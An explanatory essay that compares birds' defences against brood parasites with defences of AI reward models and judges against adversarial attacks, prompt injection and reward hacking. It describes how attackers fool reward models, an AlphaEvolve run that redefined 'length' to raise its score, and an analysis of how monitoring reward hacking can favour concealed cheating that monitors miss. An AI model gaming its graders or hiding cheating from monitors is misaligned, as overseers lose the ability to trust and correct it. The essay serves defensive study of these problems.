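Jeffrey Hoover and Scott Robinson reported a more controlled experiment with brown-headed cowbirds in their 2007 paper *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance of parasitic eggs*. They studied prothonotary warblers, which normally accept cowbird eggs, in nest boxes that ordinary predators couldn't reach. They removed the cowbird's egg from some nests and controlled whether cowbirds could get back in. When cowbirds could return, 56% of the nests that had lost the cowbird's egg were destroyed, compared with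 6% of those that still had it. When the researchers kept cowbirds out, no nests were destroyed.

Suppose that a host raises $a$ young if it keeps the parasite's egg and $b$ if it rejects it, provided the nest survives. At the experiment's rates, rejecting pays when

$$0.44\,b > 0.94\,a$$

To benefit the warblers, removing the cowbird's egg would therefore have to more than double the number of young that a surviving nest produced. Instead, nests without the egg produced 60% fewer warblers overall.

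Cowbirds also destroyed 20% of nests that had never contained a cowbird egg, perhaps to make the owners nest again and give the cowbirds another chance to lay. A nest from which a cowbird egg has been removed may look the same to a cowbird as one that never had one, so the cowbirds may not have been responding to the rejection itself, though the effect on the warbler is much the same either way.

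Retaliation can force a host to accept a parasite only if accepting leaves the host some of its own young. It couldn't force a reed warbler to accept a common cuckoo, because the cuckoo chick destroys the whole brood. That makes $a$ zero, so the warbler gains by rejecting unless retaliation is certain.

### A lure that became a signal

Hosts and parasites have opposed interests, but some animals that exploit one another's senses also need to cooperate. Males of several Mexican fish in the family Goodeidae have a yellow band on the tail that looks like a small worm or insect larva. The band triggers females' feeding response, so they approach and bite at it, which brings them close to a courting male.

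In *Evidence that sensory traps can evolve into honest signals* (2005), Constantino Macías Garcia and Elvia Ramirez compared species with more and less conspicuous bands. In species where males had the most conspicuous bands, females were less likely to treat the bands as food but still found them attractive. These females had come to distinguish the band from the food it resembles, and they still responded to real food. The researchers argue that the band is a burden to carry, so it can now indicate a male's condition.

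This defence can last because both sexes gain from mating, and the female can use information from the band. A warbler could not benefit in this way from a cuckoo's call. A similar method exists for reward models, though. Bukharin and colleagues cite a 2024 design that splits a score into one part that depends on an answer's length and another that depends on its content. Developers can then discard the length part during training instead of penalising every long answer.

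### Reward models trained on attacks

Bukharin and colleagues used their own attacks as training data to repair reward models, a method they call Adv-RM. They kept attacks that the target reward model scored above its average for ordinary answers and on which two reward models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each attack with an ordinary answer, automatically labelled the ordinary answer as better, and added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons.

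They then trained a new reward model from scratch and a new attacking model against it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. This is a stronger test than a fixed list of old attacks, because the attacker could look for new weaknesses after each repair.

The repaired reward models were also harder for a language model to exploit during training. Training against them kept improving the language model for two to three times as many steps as training against an ordinary reward model. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a public test, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The full process took the equivalent of 672 hours on one high-end chip, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the final language model worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

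The attacker wrote different outputs but still searched for them in the same way, so it would miss any weakness that its two reward models shared. Bukharin and colleagues did not test the repaired models against attacks of a different design.

### Attacks that the training left out

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested reward models against attacks they had not been trained on. They took 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three worse ones, and edited the worse answers until they outscored the good one. Some attacks made simple changes, such as misspelling or repeating words. Others used the reward model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to replace, and others used another language model to suggest words that fitted the context.

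The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of editing steps, with each failure counted as the maximum of 512.

| Training | Simple edits | Token swaps chosen from the model's internals | Plausible word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Against simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) |
| Against token swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) |
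| Against inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) |

Training against token swaps cut their success rate from 95.3% to 68.3%, but plausible word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time. Word swaps don't require access to the model's internals, so an outsider could use them more easily. Combined training gave the best overall protection, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary answers.

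These attackers could test 256 variants at each step, or about 131,000 for a single answer. A job applicant who never sees a grade can't test answers this way, so for such an attacker the rise from 49 steps to 83 may matter more than the small drop in final success. Tamber and colleagues also warn that giving the attacker fewer attempts can make a model look much more robust than it is.

Training against one attack can help or harm resistance to another. Reward models trained to ignore inserted sentences also became somewhat better at resisting simple edits. But in rerankers, which order search results, the same training slightly raised the success rate of simple edits, from 94.2% to 96.2%. Developers therefore can't assume that defences will support each other, and the same is true of mobbing and egg rejection.

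The combined training also gave slightly better results when the researchers used the reward models to train chatbots. An AI judge preferred the chatbot trained with the repaired reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 39% to 43%. The rest were ties.

Other defences have had easier tests. Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM on the same kind of near-empty answers it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on their gibberish, leaving that for future work. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a broad test of AI judges, also does not include attackers who know which defence they face.

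Some results hint at what such attackers could do. In experiments that Al Masoud and colleagues summarise, attacks got past individual defences 32% to 67% of the time. Another attack used a computer search to find the text to insert, and two standard detection methods missed at least 70% of its attempts.

### Whether a repair survives retraining

A repaired reward model stays repaired as long as its parameters are fixed, but developers regularly replace their models. Bukharin and colleagues trained each new reward model from scratch, so the collected attacks carried over from one round to the next, but nothing in the old model did. A developer who loses that collection may lose the repair when training the next model.

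Keeping the collected attacks may not be enough to protect the next reward model if it is built on a different base model, since these attacks seldom transferred between the leading reward models. Bukharin and colleagues did not test this.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that matched attacks on the chatbots succeeded 5.76% of the time on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on an update to Fable 5. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why chatbots' protections against malicious fine-tuning erode when training continues. Neither paper tests reward models, but both give developers a reason to repeat attacks on their own models after every retraining.

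### How the defences rank

Ranked by the evidence that they keep working against an opponent that adapts, the main defences come out as follows.

| Rank | Hosts | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distinctive eggs combined with egg rejection | Training against several kinds of attack |
| 2 | Egg rejection alone | Committees of different models |
| 3 | Guarding the nest | Single filters and detectors |
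| 4 | Deserting or rejecting chicks | Limits on contributors, signed feedback and private judges |

If the hosts' defences were ranked by how well they last without parasites, the first two would swap places, because leiothrix and weavers kept their ability to recognise foreign eggs while their own eggs became easier to forge. Guarding comes third because it reduces parasitism but can't stop a parasite that times its visit well. Chick rejection comes last because it is rare and, against a common cuckoo, happens too late to save the brood.

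The ranking of AI defences is less certain than the ranking of host defences. Training against attacks comes first because one research group let the attacker start again after each repair and another tried attacks left out of the training. Committees come second because they resisted attacks better than single judges, but they may do worse against an attacker who practises on the whole committee. The defences in last place might work well, but they are there because they haven't been tested directly against determined attackers, whereas chick rejection has a poor record in the field.

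It also seems that nobody has tracked a repaired reward model through several changes of base model, which would be the closest equivalent to the century in Hawaii. Other gaps would be much easier to fill. For example, researchers could test whether Adv-RM also protects against gibberish just by running Zhang and colleagues' attack on a reward model that has been through Adv-RM's two rounds of repair.

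## How far the comparison between nests and AI systems holds

A defence that works in a drongo's nest may fail in an AI system because the attacker or the learner is different. AI researchers have long disagreed about how much they can learn from biology, but most of that dispute is about whether a trained AI will pursue the goals its developers intended, not whether outsiders can exploit it.

### The dispute over biological analogies

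Supporters of biomimetic alignment look to nature for ways to give AI systems the right goals. They point out that nervous systems already inspired artificial neural networks, and that evolution has mostly produced brains whose goals help spread the animal's genes. Genes can't steer an animal from moment to moment, but they influence what its brain finds rewarding. An animal that found approaching predators rewarding would leave few descendants.

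In this view, it matters that animals have separate motives for feeding, mating and avoiding predators instead of one general drive to reproduce. One proposed reason is that other animals could manipulate a single measure of success too easily. Supporters of this view also warn that evolution arrived at this arrangement through an immense number of fatal failures, which AI developers can't risk.

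Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic, use evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people use contraception. Training an AI for one goal might likewise give it different goals that nobody predicted.

Pope (2023) rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a feared sudden jump in AI's abilities that safety methods fail to keep up with. Pope roughly estimates that a human brain makes over a billion small updates in a generation, while evolution makes one. What the brain learned is then lost at death, except for what culture passes on. Developers don't train AI this way, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same results.

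Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Natural selection can change a brain only through the genome, which contains nothing the animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. They therefore think training is more like a person's upbringing, which often does instil the intended values. The three run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer.

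Yudkowsky and Soares accept this difference but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a small genome favours simple solutions, and that the simplest way to make someone look like a good friend may be to make them one. Gradient descent can store so many patterns of conversation that this shortcut is unnecessary. They also caution against generic biological analogies.

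*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* takes a middle position. Developers choose what a model experiences and what earns reward, much as breeders did with dogs. But breeders can select for the wrong thing. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, gives the example of farmers who bred the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop and got aggressive birds that made their neighbours lay less.

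Much of this dispute doesn't affect the nest comparison, because hosts largely learn to recognise eggs within a lifetime, and the begging comparison requires only a fixed rule, whatever produced it. Pope's objection still applies wherever the mechanism differs. Reward models and gulls can both respond strongly to things outside their experience, but a reward model has no genes, so we can't use the leiothrix's century in Hawaii to predict how long repairs to a reward model will last.

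*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, an online exchange, applies the analogy to security. One participant says it correctly predicts that some inputs will fool almost any system and that attackers usually win arms races. Another replies that anyone who knows a little about deep learning should rely on that knowledge instead of the analogy, and that an analogy's fit with known facts is weak evidence that it can predict new ones. Biology doesn't clearly support the claim about attackers, since hosts can win some kinds of arms race.

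### What practice does for an attacker

A cuckoo risks an egg every time she tries to fool a host, and she lays only about 20 a year. An attacker with access to an AI judge may be able to try thousands of texts and submit only the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Drongos are expected to accept about 6.3% of cuckoo eggs, so a cuckoo that lays 20 has a 73% chance of getting at least one accepted. A filter that lets through one attack in 1,000 would give an attacker a 2% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, but a chance of over 99% in 5,000. A real attacker may do even better, because they can use each response to improve the next attempt.

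This difference weakens filters and acceptance thresholds most. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks against most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with the best results against fixed attacks could fail up to half the time once the attacker adapted. Both tested chatbots and AI agents, not reward models, but an attacker can learn even more from a reward model that returns a score.

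Some defences withstand repeated attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks against nine set-ups meant to keep a secret. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary program code, which inspected the model's answer before the user saw it, never let the secret through in 15,000 attacks. This success may not extend to AI judges, because it's much easier to write a program that recognises a known secret than one that recognises a good cover letter.

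Query access also makes some defences more valuable than they would be in a nest. A developer can limit the number of attempts, charge for them or withhold the scores, so an attacker has to rely on an attack that transfers.

### One model in many places

A cuckoo that fools a pair of warblers gets only one chick raised, whereas a text that fools a popular AI judge can work for everyone who copies it, wherever that judge is in use. This difference strengthens the case for using varied judges, and research on disease gives some idea of how much variety helps.

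Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined 102 studies of parasites and infectious diseases. In experiments, genetically diverse populations had less parasitism than uniform ones, by about 20% in wild species and about 50% in crops. In one case, farmers who mixed rice varieties halved the damage from a fungal disease.

Surveys of natural populations showed no consistent benefit from diversity. One possible reason is that parasites spread most easily among common types of host, which gives rare types an advantage and makes the population more diverse. The most diverse populations may then be the ones that parasites have attacked most. A survey of companies could mislead in the same way if the companies with the most varied judges had adopted them after an attack.

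In *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, Paplauskas (2026) reanalyzed 211 results from animals and bacteria and found that diversity seemed to protect only against parasites that use a single host species. Varied judges should similarly help most against attacks that exploit one model's quirk, and less against embedded instructions, which transfer more easily between models.

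Even separately built systems can share a weakness. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, researchers trained a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go player, in 97% of games, and the same exploit worked on two other Go programs.

Copying also helps the defender. A developer who notices an attack on a judge running on its own servers can repair that judge once and protect every user, whereas a warbler that learns to reject an egg mainly protects its own nest. With ten different judges, the developer may need ten repairs, so variety matters most against attacks that nobody has noticed yet.

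### Fast repairs and slow discoveries

Japan's azure-winged magpies took about two decades to develop a partial defence against cuckoo eggs. Developers can repair a reward model much faster. Adv-RM's full process would take about a day if 28 high-end chips could share the work evenly. This speed strengthens training against attacks and makes records of data's origins more useful.

Barnett and colleagues cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence that repeated repairs work. OpenAI released models and fixed the problems it observed, and the models became much better at following instructions. This is better evidence that repairs work in ordinary use than that they work against attackers who respond to each one. Finding a problem can also take much longer than fixing it. OpenAI took months to deal with ChatGPT's goblins, which nobody was trying to hide, while an author can tune an abstract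 to an AI reviewer in minutes.

Some repairs also make the next problem harder to find. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, an evolutionary biologist's analysis of reward hacking, treats such repairs as a form of selection. Suppose that cheating earns a reward of 1 and costs $k$, and that concealing it costs a further $c$. A monitor catches open cheating with probability $d_O$ and concealed cheating with a lower probability $d_K$. If the developer withholds the reward only when the monitor catches the cheat, the payoffs are

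$$\text{open} = 1-d_O-k \qquad \text{concealed} = 1-d_K-c-k$$

Suppose for illustration that $d_O$ is 0.9, $d_K$ is 0.3, and both costs are 0.05. Before the repair, open cheating has a payoff of 0.95 and concealed cheating 0.90. After the repair, the payoffs are 0.05 for open cheating and 0.60 for concealed cheating. The monitor flags far fewer cases, but cheating may be as common as before. If the developer instead removes the flaw that rewarded cheating, both payoffs fall below zero.

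Hochberg lists several ways in which training differs from natural selection. For example, a model doesn't reproduce, and gradient descent moves towards higher reward rather than relying on random mutations, so training can produce behaviour that the monitor misses. The analysis concerns a model that cheats during its own training, but outsiders have a similar incentive to avoid detection. If an employer rejects only the manipulative letters that a filter catches, applicants will learn to write the kind it misses. Correcting the judge's bias towards a confident tone would remove the reward for both kinds. But developers can correct only the flaws they find, so this may also leave the best-hidden attacks in place.

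Developers can also inspect a reward model's internal states, as the Zürich researchers did to detect rewording, whereas a bird can't check its own brain for signs that a cuckoo has fooled it. But anyone can inspect a model whose weights are public, so attackers may have the same advantage.

### Attackers that can do without their victims

A cuckoo chick that exhausts its foster parents may starve, and a parasite that wipes out its only host dies out too. This limits how much harm a specialised parasite can do for long, but only loosely, because another parasite can still exploit a host that the first one spares.

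The limit is weaker still for parasites with many hosts. *Molecular tracking of individual host use in the Shiny Cowbird* reports that this species uses the nests of more than 260 other species, so it could survive the loss of any one of them. Its North American relative, the brown-headed cowbird, can threaten rare hosts. *Influence of climate change and postdelisting management on long‐term population viability* attributes the recovery of Kirtland's warbler to removing cowbirds and creating new breeding habitat, though the recovery alone can't show how much each contributed. Cowbirds have also harmed some populations of the black-capped vireo, but *Fluctuating fire regimes and their historical effects on genetic variation* describes the size of their overall effect as unclear because the two species have lived together since at least the last ice age.

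Many attackers on AI systems resemble generalist parasites. A job applicant needs the employer to rely on its AI judge only once, and loses nothing if the employer later abandons it. A seller needs shoppers to keep trusting an AI assistant, but one seller's restraint would achieve little while competitors kept exaggerating. There is little direct evidence of how much such attackers hold back, but Microsoft caught companies trying to plant notes in assistants' memories, which suggests that many don't.

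This difference makes tolerance a weaker defence, because developers can't assume that exploitation will settle at a bearable level. It also gives them more reason to keep attackers out and to cap the harm that one successful attack can do.

### Hosts that left no record

Biologists can run experiments only on hosts that still exist. Suppose 100 species once relied on the same defence, which saved 60 of them while parasites wiped out the other 40. A survey today would find only the 60 survivors, so the defence would look perfect. The survey would also miss many hosts that had driven their parasites away, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

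*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that if intelligent species often developed goals that led them to stop reproducing, there should be traces of them, such as ruined cities. It treats the absence of such traces as evidence that this is rare. That reasoning works less well for small birds, because a warbler species that cuckoos drove to extinction might leave a few bones but no sign of the cause.

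Survivorship bias is most a problem for claims about acceptance and tolerance, which may look sustainable only because the host species that died out from them can no longer be observed. It matters less for experiments on how a defence works. For example, the variation in drongos' eggs makes them harder to forge, regardless of what happened to other species. Failed defences are easier to study in AI security because researchers can rebuild them and attack them again, as Nasr and colleagues did. But companies don't have to publish successful attacks on their own systems, so the record of AI failures is also incomplete.

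### Designs that birds could not evolve

A warbler can't directly check whether a chick is its own, but a developer can sometimes check the quality that matters instead of a cue for it. For example, if a program rewards only correct answers to mathematics problems, neither a confident tone nor gibberish earns a reward.

The check still has to measure the right thing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes people's experience with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs to raise a score calculated by an evaluation program. One user found that the system had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant. An AI critic that looked for known loopholes beforehand caught many of them, but others appeared during the search. A sound check can also miss harm outside its scope. For example, a model can acquire a backdoor even when it is trained on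 tasks with checkable answers. Some qualities, such as the sincerity of a cover letter, are beyond what any program can check.

Developers who need a learned score can keep updating the model that produces it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes methods that train the reward model and the language model against each other, so that the reward model learns from the answers that currently exploit it. It warns that the two models can converge on the same error, and that the process still needs outside human judgements.

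Developers can also avoid optimising hard against the score. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring and outscores every answer that doesn't. If the developer generates ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance of choosing an exploit is about 0.1%. With 1,000 answers it is about 10%, and with 100,000 the developer will almost certainly choose one. A persistent attacker's chances grow in the same way, but here the developer decides how many attempts to make.

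In reinforcement learning, penalizing drift from the starting point or stopping early limits the search. Both give up some possible improvement, and the learned score can't show when to stop. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers imitation safer still, because a model that copies good examples has little incentive to exploit a grader. But the paper expects plain imitation to reach only about human performance.

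These limits apply only to the developer's own training, and an outsider can search as hard as their access allows. To defend against outsiders, the developer has to make a very high score less valuable. For example, an employer with 1,000 applicants could shortlist the judge's top 100 and draw ten at random for interview. A manipulative letter with the highest score would then have a 10% chance of an interview instead of a guaranteed one, but so would the best honest letter. The lottery would also give little protection if 100 applicants used the same trick, because they could fill the whole shortlist.
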